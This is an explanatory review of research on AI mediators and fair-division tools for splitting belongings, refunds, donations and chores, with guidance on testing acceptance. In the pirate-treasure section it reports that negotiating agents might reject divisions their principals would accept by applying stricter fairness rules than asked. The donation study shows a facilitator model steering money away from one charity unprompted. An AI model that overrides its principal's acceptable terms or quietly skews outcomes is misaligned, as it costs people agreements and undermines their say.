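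A trained network can compute the division, as long as a separate step checks and repairs the result. *FAIRFORMER* (2026) presents a neural network that takes a table of valuations and assigns the items. Its best version averaged about 97 percent of the highest possible product of everyone's points. A repair step then made all the network's divisions envy-free up to one item within three passes. Since the guarantee comes from the repair step, a designer could add a similar step to a conversational model.

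A model can also stay out of the terms and only help people talk, by summarising, asking questions and drawing in whoever is quiet. The resulting agreement has no fairness guarantee, but people keep their say in it. Losing that say probably explains much of Spliddit's poor showing in the kitchen experiment. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) tested a related idea with 181 people. An AI interviewer collected personal experiences of policy issues, and an interactive display showed these experiences beside the predicted support for each policy. All participants then saw decisions that went against their own preferences, and those who had used the display considered the decisions more legitimate than the others did. The decisions concerned public policy, though, so no participant stood to lose a possession.

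Nobody seems to have tested a conversational model paired with a fair-division solver on people in a dispute. Experiments so far have covered models that judge divisions, propose terms or run discussions, all without a solver.

### How models divide things

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hadi Hosseini and Samarth Khanna gave the ten problems from the Bonn questionnaire to four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model answered each problem 100 times.

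The students in Bonn had mostly tried to make the totals equal. The models rarely did so unless the most equal division was also envy-free. In one problem where the two aims conflicted, 33 percent of the students chose the division with identical totals. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did.

The models rarely used money to make the division more equal. In the problem with three goods and 5 units of money, 55 percent of the students used the money to make all three totals equal, compared with 8 percent of GPT-4o's answers, 2 percent of Gemini's and none from the other two models. The models rarely used it to remove envy either. About 13 percent of the students found the envy-free division that wasted nothing, compared with 4 percent of Gemini's answers and none from the other models. In another test, where everybody valued the goods identically, every model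 except GPT-4o split the money equally, which left whoever got the worse good envious and with a lower total.

The results changed when Hosseini and Khanna let the models pick from a menu of four or five divisions, mostly the students' most popular answers. GPT-4o picked the division that gave everyone the same total more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70 percent of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama picked it less than 2 percent of the time, and Gemini most often picked the division with the highest combined total.

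So GPT-4o and Claude may have favoured equal totals all along but failed to find them. The models' explanations support this, since they often gave each good in turn to whoever valued it most, compared numbers wrongly or misused a definition. But the menu may also have prompted the preference, because equal totals stand out in a short list. Instructions helped little. When the prompt told GPT-4o that it cared about equality, it minimised the gap between totals in only about 17 percent of its answers, and the other models did worse. The answers also changed with the order in which the prompt listed the goods or the people, which should not affect the division.

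Models have become much better at arithmetic since 2024, so the difference between the divisions they can pick from a list and those they can find themselves has probably shrunk. Better arithmetic doesn't ensure that a model will judge a division as people do.

### Models in the place of the people affected

Han and colleagues tested newer models on that kind of judgement. They used the pirate scenarios that 150 people had judged in the treasure experiment. Each model stood in for every participant in turn and answered the same ten questions in the same order, giving about 1,500 answers per model. The last two columns of this table cover the participants who could see everyone's shares:

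| | Matched the individual person's answer | Called the share acceptable | Kept the share when offered a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4-14B | 67% | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 63% | 58% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 43% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 61% | 30% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 28% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 42% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 25% | 46% |

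All seven models accepted fewer shares than people did. Most of them, especially those built for advanced reasoning, called envy-free shares fair more often than people did and all other kinds of shares fair less often. Phi-4-14B, the smallest model, matched people most closely, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest, ranked fourth.

No model could have matched every answer, because people who saw the same division often disagreed about it. But the match rates are poor even allowing for that. If any swap counts as matching any other, a program that ignored the treasure and always answered "acceptable" to the acceptability question and "swap" to the swap question would have matched about 71 percent of people's answers. That is more than any of the seven models did.

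The models agreed with people most when a share was very small or very large. People also agreed with each other in those cases, so a mediator has little need of a second opinion there. The models agreed with people least in the difficult cases, where a share meets only a weak guarantee.

When participants could see the other pirates' valuations, the models also made more than 80 percent of the swaps that would have left neither side worse off, while people made fewer than half of them. A substantial fraction of people made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most models never did. Some of those people may have clicked by mistake, and none of them lost any money. But in Lee and colleagues' snack experiment, generous offers helped make groups content with a division, even when nobody accepted them.

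This matters if people send models to negotiate for them. An agent acting for Ben might insist on an envy-free division and never offer Ana the lamp. With the piano, chair and mirror, where no envy-free division exists, it might refuse everything, including terms Ben would have accepted. "A stricter rule is not a safer one," Han and colleagues warn, because the people the system serves lose out when agreements are missed. A mediating model that guesses what Ana would accept could make the same mistake by discarding good divisions before she sees them.

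Which fairness standard the models used depended largely on how the question was worded. Han and colleagues used another model to classify the written reasoning of three of the models. When a model was shown only its own share, it checked in 75 to 100 percent of cases whether it had at least a quarter of the value. When it was shown everyone's shares and valuations and asked whether its own share was acceptable, it checked for envy in 56 to 95 percent of cases. When it was offered a swap, it mostly considered only its own gain, unless the division was envy-free. A designer who writes "Would Ben trade?" instead of "Would Ben accept this?" in a prompt may therefore unintentionally change the fairness rule the model applies.

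Han and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, here the human answers. Phi-4-14B improved on the acceptability question, but only by giving the most common answer whether the division was fair or not. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy on the swap question fell by more than 40 percent. The researchers suspect that the answers of 150 people are too few to learn from. Even with more answers, a model trained to give one answer couldn't represent people who disagree.

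### A refund dispute

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had a language model mediate an angry dispute. They asked 164 people to play an online seller, while GPT-4o played a buyer who wanted a refund for a basketball jersey. The buyer insisted that the wrong jersey had arrived, the seller insisted that the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. They had to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies. Each seller first divided 100 points among these issues to show how much each one mattered to them, and could earn up to $3 extra for getting what they had prioritized.

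Fifty-five sellers had an AI mediator, 50 had a human mediator recruited from the same website, and 59 had no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see both sides' points and could write a message after each turn. The AI mediator used two models and no solver. A small model rated from one to ten how badly the conversation needed help, and a larger one wrote a message when the rating exceeded seven.

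The AI mediators offered specific packages. In one, the buyer would apologise briefly, and the seller would take down their review the same day and give a 20 percent store credit. A typical human mediator told the two sides that they "will have to make some compromises". AI mediators suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of the points where they could have spoken, compared with 7 percent for human mediators.

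The clearest result is that sellers' messages expressed less negative emotion, such as anger, after the AI mediator spoke. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.24 just before and 0.18 just after (p < 0.01). It didn't fall significantly after a human mediator spoke. Negative emotion might have fallen anyway, so Hale and Gratch also looked at disputes without a mediator, at the moments when the small model would have stepped in, and found no significant fall there either. However, GPT-4.1 scored the messages. When people scored a sample of them, their ratings agreed moderately with the model's on anger (a correlation of 0.58) but not at all on fear (0.03). Both emotions counted towards the total.

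Calmer sellers did not clearly reach more agreements. Somebody walked away from 47.3 percent of disputes with an AI mediator, 54.2 percent with no mediator and 58.0 percent with a human mediator. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.53). With about 50 disputes in each group, the gap between the AI and human mediators would have needed to be nearly 20 points to be statistically significant, so the AI mediator may have had a useful effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

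The evidence that the AI mediators helped the two sides find better deals is also weak. Two people can both gain from trading concessions when they care about different things, for instance if the buyer mainly wants the refund and the seller mainly wants the bad review gone. The more a pair's priorities differed, the better the AI mediators did compared with the human ones. This effect just missed significance for the two sides' combined points (p = 0.056) but was significant for the sellers' own points (p = 0.04). However, a dispute that ended without a deal counted as zero points for both sides, so the AI mediators may have produced better deals or simply more of them.

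Hale and Gratch report no ratings of how fair the sellers thought the deals were. The mediators were also novices, so the experiment doesn't show that a model does better than a trained mediator.

### What a solver would have added

The refund dispute had numbers on both sides, so a solver could have used them. The buyer's points were 57 for the refund, 16 for the removal of the seller's review, 14 for keeping his own review up and 13 for an apology. The average seller gave 38.9 points to refusing the refund, 30.3 to the removal of the buyer's review, 15.7 to keeping their own review up and 15.1 to an apology. If both sides can apologise and a partial refund counts as half, the rule that maximises the product of points compares packages like these, all of which include both apologies:

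| Refund | Buyer's review | Seller's review | Buyer's points | Seller's points | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | removed | stays up | 70 | 61.1 | 4,277 |
| full | removed | removed | 86 | 45.4 | 3,904 |
| partial | removed | removed | 57.5 | 64.9 | 3,729 |
| none | removed | removed | 29 | 84.3 | 2,445 |

The package in the top row has the highest product of any possible package. Most people wouldn't reach it first, because removing both reviews looks more even-handed than letting one stand, and a model without a solver might never propose it. But the solver can't persuade an angry seller to refund the money, and for that the calming messages may matter as much as the arithmetic.

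The guarantee would also have depended on when the sellers gave their numbers. Hale and Gratch asked them to state their priorities again after the dispute, and the two sets of rankings had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of that change may be due to carelessness, and some sellers may have persuaded themselves that they liked what they got. But an argument can change what people want. Suppose a seller who began with the average numbers becomes so annoyed that she now gives 55 points to refusing the refund, 20 to the removal of the buyer's review, 13 to keeping her own and 12 to the apology. The package in the top row would be worth only 45 points to her. The rule would instead choose the partial refund with both reviews removed, worth 57.5 points to the buyer and 59.5 to her.

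A mediator should therefore ask for the numbers again after the discussion, just before the solver runs. This gives people a second chance to misreport, and by then they have heard a lot about what the other side wants. The mediator can reduce the risk by telling both sides at the start that it will ask twice, and by privately questioning any large change before accepting it.

### Five minutes to split a donation

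Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested models that only facilitate discussion. Their 879 participants met online in groups of three to divide a total of $7,200 in real money among charities. In each of three rounds, they privately split the money between three charities, discussed it for five minutes, and then privately split it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on where the money went.

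In the larger of the two experiments, 225 groups each did one round without a facilitator and two with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which acted as a summariser in one and a questioner in the other. The questioner stepped in when, for example, a group agreed too quickly or one member stayed quiet. The model was instructed not to suggest splits or add ideas of its own.

| | No facilitator | Summariser | Questioner |
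|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the group's consensus score (0 to 100) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Messages written by people, per group | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Change in the share given to the Global Fund for Women | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |

Neither kind of facilitation improved consensus significantly, but there was little room for improvement, since more than half of the groups without a facilitator agreed perfectly after talking. Looking back on the three rounds, participants still preferred having a facilitator (p < 0.001). Many who preferred one praised it for including everyone, but their ratings after each round showed no gain in feeling heard, and the quieter members didn't write a larger share of the messages. Those who preferred to talk without one mostly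 said that their group had agreed anyway. People who had said beforehand that the result mattered to them were less likely to prefer talking without a facilitator, which suggests that facilitation may be more welcome in a real dispute than in this task.

The shift in the money is more worrying. The Global Fund for Women's share fell by 5.5 percentage points with the questioner and 3.8 with the summariser (p < 0.001), although no instruction mentioned the charity. Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators changed the outcome by repeating the splits people had proposed, which turned an unusual suggestion into a starting point for everybody else. That explanation fits the summariser better than the questioner, which had the larger effect. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, because it would remain significant after a strict correction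 for all 18 comparisons (nine charities with two facilitators).

Nobody in these groups was dividing anything they would take home, so the experiment can't show whether a facilitator makes people more willing to accept their own share. It does show that a mediator can change the result without proposing one and without anybody feeling pushed. In a dispute between two people, every point one loses goes to the other. If the model opens its summary with "Ana suggests that she takes the sofa and the lamp", that may help Ana more than any argument she makes. A designer can have the model collect both proposals before it repeats either, and compare the results of similar disputes with and without the facilitator to see whether one kind of person keeps losing.

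### Neutrality and advice

People seem to trust a model's neutrality less the more it contributes. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) reports on students who helped design an AI mediator for project teams. They saw it as neutral when it restated members' views for one another, but less neutral when it advised or challenged them. It seemed impartial because it would not have to live with the consequences, but in a deadlock students could dismiss its challenge for the same reason.

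People can also judge a message differently when they think an AI wrote it. In a survey experiment on the project page *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, participants read a heated online argument followed by a facilitator's message, which some believed an AI had written and others a person. The wording was identical, but people rated the facilitator as less warm and less competent when they thought it was an AI. The difference was much smaller among those who had already encountered the AI facilitator. Esch and colleagues' students didn't mind an AI label on the decision about which topic they got, so people may doubt an AI's tact more than its ability to sort out preferences.

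These findings favour dividing the work so that the model never has to say what is fair. The solver can list the divisions that meet the agreed standard, and the model can explain how they differ and ask about anything not included in the numbers. Ana and Ben's two envy-free splits differ only in who gets the lamp, so the model would ask what each of them needs it for. Their answers, rather than the model's preferences, then decide who gets it, which matters because models' preferences differ from people's and from each other's.

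This arrangement gives up some options that a model acting alone could offer, such as letting Ben borrow the lamp for the winter. The model could still raise these as questions if it tells both sides that the solver hasn't checked them. When the list is very long, as with rent, the solver should first narrow it by a stricter rule, such as the maximin solution. Otherwise, the model will again be choosing the result by choosing what to mention.

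### Services that people already use

The best-documented AI service for dividing property is amica, which the Legal Services Commission of South Australia runs for separating couples throughout Australia. It launched in 2020, before language-model chatbots became common, and uses a questionnaire instead of a conversation. Couples list what they own and owe and answer questions about their relationship, and amica suggests a split. In an example on its page *Fairly divide up your money and property*, one partner gets 45 percent, or $450,000, and the other gets 55 percent.

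Legal Futures' *Australia uses AI to help separating couples split assets* reports that amica's suggested splits took account of what similar couples commonly agreed and how courts generally handle such disputes. The splits don't come from any of the rules in fair-division theory. In *Low-cost online tool 'amica' assists more than 17,000 couples in separation matters*, Australia's Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, describes the result as what a court would probably consider "just and equitable". The tool draws on 1,300 family-law scenarios, and a lawyer checks every suggestion. An agreement costs a couple $297, and draft court orders for property cost $990. Rowland adds that the tool isn't suitable where there has been family violence.

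Amica predicts what each partner is legally entitled to and doesn't ask which possessions they value most. That may help people accept its suggestions, because a couple who reject the split know roughly what a judge would do instead. It also means partners can't gain by misreporting their preferences, though they could still hide assets.

The Legal Services Commission of South Australia's *LSC Annual Report 23 24* gives yearly figures for amica and for the conferences in which lawyers help separating couples to settle:

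| | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People using amica | 3,944 | 3,430 | 3,950 |
| Divisions of assets that amica suggested | 585 | 584 | 642 |
| Property or parenting agreements made with amica | 339 | 405 | 267 |
| Lawyer-assisted conferences held | 1,260 | 1,192 | 1,046 |
| Share of those conferences that settled | 83% | 82% | 82% |

The ratio of agreements to suggestions in the latest year (267 to 642, or 42 percent) isn't an acceptance rate, because the agreements include parenting plans, which involve no suggested split, and a couple may sign an agreement that differs from the suggestion. The conferences' 82 percent settlement rate isn't comparable either, since it leaves out the quarter of planned conferences that never took place. Counting those, about 61 percent of the conferences organised in 2023–24 ended in a settlement.

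amica's own website reports more than 17,000 registered matters, 7,000 suggested divisions and 2,000 agreements since the launch, so roughly one registered matter in eight has led to an agreement. Some of the others presumably wanted only an estimate, settled by other means or got back together. The website also claims to have saved the courts more than $80 million, at $20,000 per person. That matches 2,000 agreements between two people each, as if all of them would otherwise have gone to court.

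Many of the suggested divisions seem to have gone to one partner alone. The Legal Services Commission of South Australia says that more than 5,000 people have used amicaone, a version of amica that suggests a split without inviting the former partner. The user can estimate the former partner's finances. This can help someone who doesn't know what to expect, but it can also bring back the self-serving estimates that Babcock and colleagues found in their mock lawsuit, and each side's estimate now seems to have official backing.

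These figures don't show how many couples accepted the suggested split, changed it, kept to it afterwards or complained about it. The Commission has the suggestions and the agreements on the same system, so it could work out how many couples accepted or changed the split.

There is even less evidence on services built on language models. Resolution.inc (2026) announced a platform on 4 December 2026 on which businesses, customers and AI agents can settle disputes by agreement or mediation, but the launch is too recent for any settlement rates. In CBA National Magazine's *Le bien-fondé de la médiation judiciaire assistée par IA* (2026), Jason Ward argues that Canadian courts already have nearly everything they need to host AI mediation for families and lack only the will. Family Law's *Family Mediation Council warns separating couples against relying on AI* reports the UK council's warning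 about relying on AI for decisions about divorce. No provider of a language-model mediator seems to have published rates of use, settlement or complaint for disputes over rent, chores or shared furniture. Many people may already be asking chatbots to settle such disputes, but nobody is counting how often both sides agree with the answer.

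## Testing whether people accept an outcome

To measure how often people agree with its mediator, a provider can count acceptance or compliance, and the right choice depends on what the mediator is for. Ana and Ben need to accept on the day, because the van leaves only once. For housemates dividing chores, whether they are still doing them a month later matters more than whether they liked the division on the first evening.

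The evaluator should name one main result before collecting any data. If a mediator changes nothing, testing eight unrelated measures still gives about a one-in-three chance that at least one will look significant. Yang and Nyarko (2026) handled this well in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*. In their experiment, pairs negotiated the sale of a web domain. In half of the pairs, a language model then interviewed each side in private and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the first one only if both accepted. Their main outcome was satisfaction with the final agreement, and they corrected the tests of four other ratings for the number of comparisons.

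### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of one's own share | How much somebody likes or dislikes it | Whether they would refuse it |
| Rating of the group's result | Concern about how others fared | Whether the others share that concern |
| Acceptability question | Whether a share clears somebody's minimum | Whether they would rather have another share |
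| Swap question | Whether somebody wants another share | Whether they think their own is unfair |
| Refusal at a cost | Objections worth paying for | Milder objections |
| Changes made | Objections people act on | People who keep quiet to avoid upsetting others |
| Impasse | Complete breakdown | Whether the proposal deserved refusal |
| Carrying out the agreement | Whether it survives daily life | Whether people comply willingly |

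Two of these questions produced results of 73 and 31 percent for similar shares of pirate treasure. Smaller changes in wording also matter. Han and colleagues found that language models approved fewer divisions when the question used the word "fair" instead of "acceptable", or asked about the whole allocation instead of the model's own share, and they note that earlier work found a similar sensitivity in people. An evaluator should therefore use the same wording in every version of a test and report it with the result.

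The acceptance rate also depends on whether the evaluator counts people or groups. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, both sides accepted the model's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87 percent. Only one side accepted in nine of the other pairs, so 139 of the 150 individual decisions, or 93 percent, were acceptances. The gap was much wider in a study of small claims courts in Maine, where 67 percent of the people who went through mediation thought the settlement was fair, but both sides thought so in only 44 percent of cases. A division needs everyone's agreement, so the share of groups in which everyone accepted is more useful.

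An acceptance rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what happens to people who refuse. Yang and Nyarko's negotiators could refuse and keep the deal they already had, so those who accepted presumably expected to be no worse off. In Hale and Gratch's refund dispute, anyone who walked away lost the chance of a bonus, so people had a reason to accept even a poor deal.

What people have to give up matters just as much. The model's proposals left the price unchanged in 73 of 75 pairs. Mostly they added terms the pairs had not thought of, such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer. The 87 percent acceptance rate is therefore for additions to a deal people had already made, and it does not predict how many would accept a division in which they lost the lamp.

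An evaluator can measure how strongly Ana and Ben object to a division by asking each of them, separately, for the most they would pay to reopen it. The evaluator then draws a fee at random between $0 and $10. Anyone who named at least that much pays the fee, and the talks reopen. Since the amount they name decides only whether they pay, not how much, they have no reason to misstate it.

A test of whether people accept an outcome is probably flawed if nobody ever refuses it. McEwen and Maiman (1984) argue in *Mediation in Small Claims Court* that the best evidence of real consent is that people sometimes reject tentative agreements. About 35 percent of the mediations in the Maine courts they studied ended without an agreement.

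### Separating the decider from the decision

How often people accept a mediator's division depends on what they think of both the division and whoever made it. To separate the two effects, an evaluator has to vary one and hold the other fixed. Esch and colleagues varied the stated source of the division, telling some students that an AI had assigned their topics and others that the lecturer would assign them. Gal and colleagues varied the division itself, showing Spliddit users two sets of prices that both came from an algorithm.

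Doing both at once is better. Suppose four groups of people in Ana's position each see one of her two envy-free splits, attributed either to a computer or to a mutual friend, and accept it at these invented rates:

| | Computer | Friend |
|---|---|---|
| Sofa and lamp | 80% | 84% |
| Sofa only | 55% | 75% |

The label saying who decided makes a difference of 4 points when the totals are close and 20 when they are not. An evaluator who tested only the even split would conclude that people hardly care who decides, and would miss that they do care when the result looks bad. Detecting this pattern takes a large sample, because showing that two label effects differ by a given amount requires about four times as many people as showing an average label effect of that size.

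Labelling a division as the work of a human or an algorithm can involve lying to participants. To avoid this, the evaluator can have a human mediator and the algorithm divide the same items, use only the cases where they reach the same division, and truthfully name either one as the source. With four items they will often agree, though the disputes where they agree may be easier than most.

In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, people who received a proposal were more satisfied than those who did not (5.64 against 4.90 out of 7) and rated the agreement fairer (5.55 against 4.84). But only those who received a proposal were interviewed after negotiating, so some of the gain may come from the attention, as Yang and Nyarko acknowledge. A stricter comparison would interview everyone, then give half of the pairs a neatly written copy of their own deal instead of a proposal.

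### Whom to recruit, and for what

Most of the experiments on fair division share a few faults, and the remedies are usually known.

- The stakes are imaginary. People lose nothing by calling a room fair if they will never pay for it. Participants should divide things they will keep or chores they will have to do.
- Participants are strangers, who bring no grudges to the kitchen and take none home.
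- Everyone goes through the phases in the same order, as in Lee and colleagues' snack experiment. Separate groups, or a random order, would fix this.
- Pay is flat. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* did this so that nobody would have a reason to answer untruthfully, but nobody had a reason to think hard about a share either. Paying out one randomly chosen decision gives people a reason to take each of them seriously.
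- The session ends after an hour, while resentment about dishes builds up over weeks.
- People rate a result that they cannot refuse.

In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), 38 students prepared for an imagined quarrel with a roommate over chores, guests and quiet hours. They talked to an AI or a human mediator for about ten minutes and then rated their trust, confidence and readiness. This may be a reasonable way to test preparation, but it cannot show whether two roommates would have settled. The analysis also tested the change within each group separately. If one group improves significantly and the other does not, the difference between the groups may still be due to chance, so an evaluator has to compare the two changes directly.

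*SpeakSoftly* (2026) describes a tool that suggests gentler wording to couples while they argue by text. After supervised sessions, couples used it for four weeks whenever a real conflict arose, and filled in a questionnaire the same day. A mediator for chores could be tested the same way. But the analysis included only participants who had used all three versions of the tool in three separate conflicts, so it left out couples who gave up after one argument. A provider most needs to hear from these couples, and a test of acceptance should count them as having stopped using the tool.

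### How many people are enough

Suppose the true acceptance rates are the 85 and 78 percent from the pirate experiment, for proportional shares and shares that are only proportional up to one item. The number of independent judgements needed in each arm (the people who see one version) is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference that does not exist to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does. Here n = 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.1716) / 0.0049, or about 480.

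With a sample of 60, the experiment had about a one-in-six chance of detecting a true difference of 7 percentage points. Its non-significant result therefore doesn't show that people accept the two kinds of share equally often. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 7 points in favour of the weaker guarantee to about 20 points in favour of the stronger one. A designer who drops proportionality because of this result could lower the acceptance rate by about 20 points.

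Hale and Gratch's comparison of AI and human mediators has the same problem. They would need about 340 disputes per arm to confirm a gap in walk-aways as large as the one they observed.

Showing that people accept two methods about equally often requires a different test. The evaluator first decides how large a shortfall in acceptance would be tolerable, then checks that the whole confidence interval stays within that limit. If people accept both methods 80 percent of the time, ruling out a shortfall of more than 10 points takes about 250 independent judgements for each method, and ruling out more than 5 points takes about 1,000.

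Judgements within a group are rarely independent. Housemates see the same division, hear the same complaints and may catch each other's mood. When whole groups of m people go into one arm or the other, and the correlation between members' answers is ρ, the evaluator has to multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For groups of three and a correlation of 0.3, that is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6.

| True acceptance rates | Independent judgements per arm | Groups of three per arm |
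|---|---|---|
| 85% and 78% | 480 | 256 |
| 80% and 70% | 291 | 156 |
| 80% and 60% | 79 | 43 |

Repeated answers from one person need the same correction. In the pirate experiment, each person judged two shares of each kind. If those two answers also had a correlation of 0.3, the 60 answers gave about as much information as 46 independent answers.

A pilot can show whether a correlation of 0.3 is realistic. If the two sides' decisions in Yang and Nyarko's pairs had been unrelated, both would have accepted in 0.927 × 0.927 = 86 percent of pairs. Both actually accepted in 87 percent, which implies a correlation of about 0.1. In Maine, 67 percent of people thought the settlement fair. If their opinions had been unrelated, both sides would have thought it fair in 45 percent of cases, and the actual figure was 44 percent. Housemates probably have more reason to feel alike than opponents in court,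 who may have little.

The analysis should also treat the group as the unit. Yang and Nyarko repeated their analysis with standard errors that allow for correlation within pairs, and the results barely changed. Han and colleagues checked their main claims with a model that gives each participant their own baseline. Evaluators can combine both methods when people in groups each answer several questions.

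### Simulated disputants

Recruiting 480 people per arm is expensive, so researchers might use language models as the disputants instead. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentMediation, a system in which models play both the parties and the mediator. It uses 330 real civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. The parties state their claims, the mediator receives the facts and proposes a solution, and they bargain for up to five rounds. Each party then chooses "accept", "uncertain" or "reject", and rates its satisfaction on a five-step scale, which the system converts to a score from 0 to 100. A mediation succeeds only if every party accepts.

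The researchers could also give the parties a style of handling conflict:

| Style given to the parties | Mediations that succeeded | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 55 |
| One party competes | 29% | 43 |
| All compete | 11% | 35 |
| All avoid conflict | 37% | 45 |
| All accommodate | 97% | 53 |
| All collaborate | 99% | 61 |

The success rate ranges from 11 to 99 percent depending on the style the researchers told the models to adopt. To estimate the rate for real people, an evaluator would have to know how many people have each style, and that models assigned a style refuse when people with that style would. The accommodating parties accepted more often than those with no assigned style but were slightly less satisfied, so even in the simulation a high acceptance rate doesn't show that the parties were satisfied.

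Chen and colleagues had legal experts compare their system's transcripts of 20 disputes with versions that other experts had reconstructed. The experts usually found the two equally good. This shows that the transcripts are plausible, but not that the real parties would have accepted the same terms, because nobody compared the simulated decisions with real ones.

Where researchers have compared simulated and real behaviour, they have found differences. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, gave models the jersey dispute and personality profiles sampled from the people in 248 human conversations. More neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, but none of the three models showed this. More agreeable models ended up with fewer points, a pattern not found among people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User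 Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the place of simulated customers dealing with an AI service agent. The simulated customers were too cooperative and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. One model, GPT-5.1, rated the service 18 percent of the scale higher than people did.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) suggests that an evaluator can't correct for simulated people being too agreeable by subtracting a fixed amount. On tasks that an AI agent never completed with simulated users, it succeeded 31 percent of the time with Americans. On tasks that it completed 60 percent of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39 percent of the time with Americans. The simulation underestimated the agent's success on the first group of tasks and overestimated it on the second.

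Simulated disputants help find faults that anybody can see in a transcript. For example, the mediator may propose a division that breaks its own rule, forget a claim, or reveal one side's numbers to the other. The evaluator can also swap the parties' names to see whether the division changes, or make one party stubborn to see whether it ends up with more. Thousands of simulated runs cost little, and a mediator that reveals one side's numbers in any of them is not ready for real disputants.

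### Do mediated agreements last?

The best evidence comes from courts, where human mediators have settled small claims for decades. Most of these disputes are about money owed, and none involved a fair-division algorithm.

In 1979 and 1980, McEwen and Maiman's team interviewed people in Maine four to eight weeks after their cases, and telephoned again after six to eighteen months if the defendant had not yet paid in full. According to a summary by the Resolution Systems Institute, an American non-profit that collects research on court mediation, defendants paid in full in 71 percent of the cases that settled in mediation and 34 percent of those that a judge decided.

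McEwen and Maiman credit the difference largely to consent, since people feel bound by terms they agreed to. But the courts did not assign cases at random. Where mediation failed and a judge then decided, 53 percent of defendants paid in full, about halfway between the rates for mediated cases and other judged cases, even though these defendants had not agreed to any terms. Either the attempt at mediation helped, or the people who tried it were more likely to pay anyway. Neil Vidmar, whose study the US Office of Justice Programs summarises, pointed to whether defendants admit owing something. Someone who admits part of a debt may be more willing both to compromise and to pay. In 1995, however, Roselle Wissler compared mediated and judged cases in four courts around Boston and, according to the Resolution Systems Institute, concluded that the differences came from the process, not the kind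 of case.

Later figures are less encouraging about how long agreements survive. Resolution Systems Institute's *District Court, Small Claims Division Mediation in Michigan* describes a 2004 survey of 600 plaintiffs, in which 79 percent of mediated cases led to full or partial payment, against 56 percent of the others. Counting partial payment is generous. In *The Efficacy of Mandatory Mediation in Courts of Limited Jurisdiction*, Flynn and Kirgis (2025) used a stricter measure for cases in Missoula, Montana, from 2019 to 2023, counting a settlement as lasting only if the court did not have to step in again. Many cases settled at first, but fewer than half of those sent to mediation ended in a lasting settlement, and agreements reached by video were significantly less likely to last than those made in person. Even this measure counts a settlement as lasting if one side broke it and the other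 was too tired to go back to court.

The Maine research also found that people were more likely to keep an agreement when the terms were specific, when both sides owed something, when the person who owed thought the terms fair, and when the two had a long-standing relationship. They were less likely to keep agreements with costly terms or long timetables. Flynn and Kirgis report from the same research that only 52 percent paid in full when a settlement called for future payments. Agreements about chores have most of the features that help, but they have no end date.

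Few researchers follow up with people afterwards. In a table of evidence on mediation, Department of Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes* lists no study of long-term satisfaction for business, employment, personal injury or small claims disputes. It lists one study of compliance for business disputes and one for small claims, and neither had a significant result.

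### A test plan for a chore-splitting mediator

The mediator in this plan interviews three housemates about their chores and proposes a weekly division. The main question is whether households stick to its divisions about as well as to ones they work out by talking. The thresholds are judgements, and a provider could justify different ones.

| Stage | What to do | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
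| Simulation | Run several hundred simulated households, some with a stubborn member, and repeat the runs with the names swapped | A division that breaks the promised fairness rule or changes with the names, or a leaked private answer |
| Pilot | Try the whole procedure on 30 households and estimate the correlation between housemates' answers | Nobody refuses or changes anything, in which case the test needs fixing first |
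| Recruitment | Find 300 households of three who already live together, and draw lots to send half to the mediator and half to talk. Pay people for answering questions, never for accepting or complying | Noticeably more households drop out of the mediator's arm |
| First evening | Interview everyone privately. Half then divide the chores by talking. The others see the mediator's proposal, accept or refuse in private, and talk if anyone refuses | All three accept in fewer than half of the mediator's households |
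| Next day | Ask each person the acceptability question, the swap question and for both fairness ratings | In more than one in ten households that accepted, somebody says they agreed only to end the discussion |
| Weeks one to four | Each housemate reports separately who did what. A household has kept its division if all three say in week four that they still follow it, or a version they all agreed to | The confidence interval for the difference from talking extends below −15 points |
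| Six months | Ask again, and ask who does the most | The person who spoke least on the first evening does more of the work than their counterpart in the talking households |

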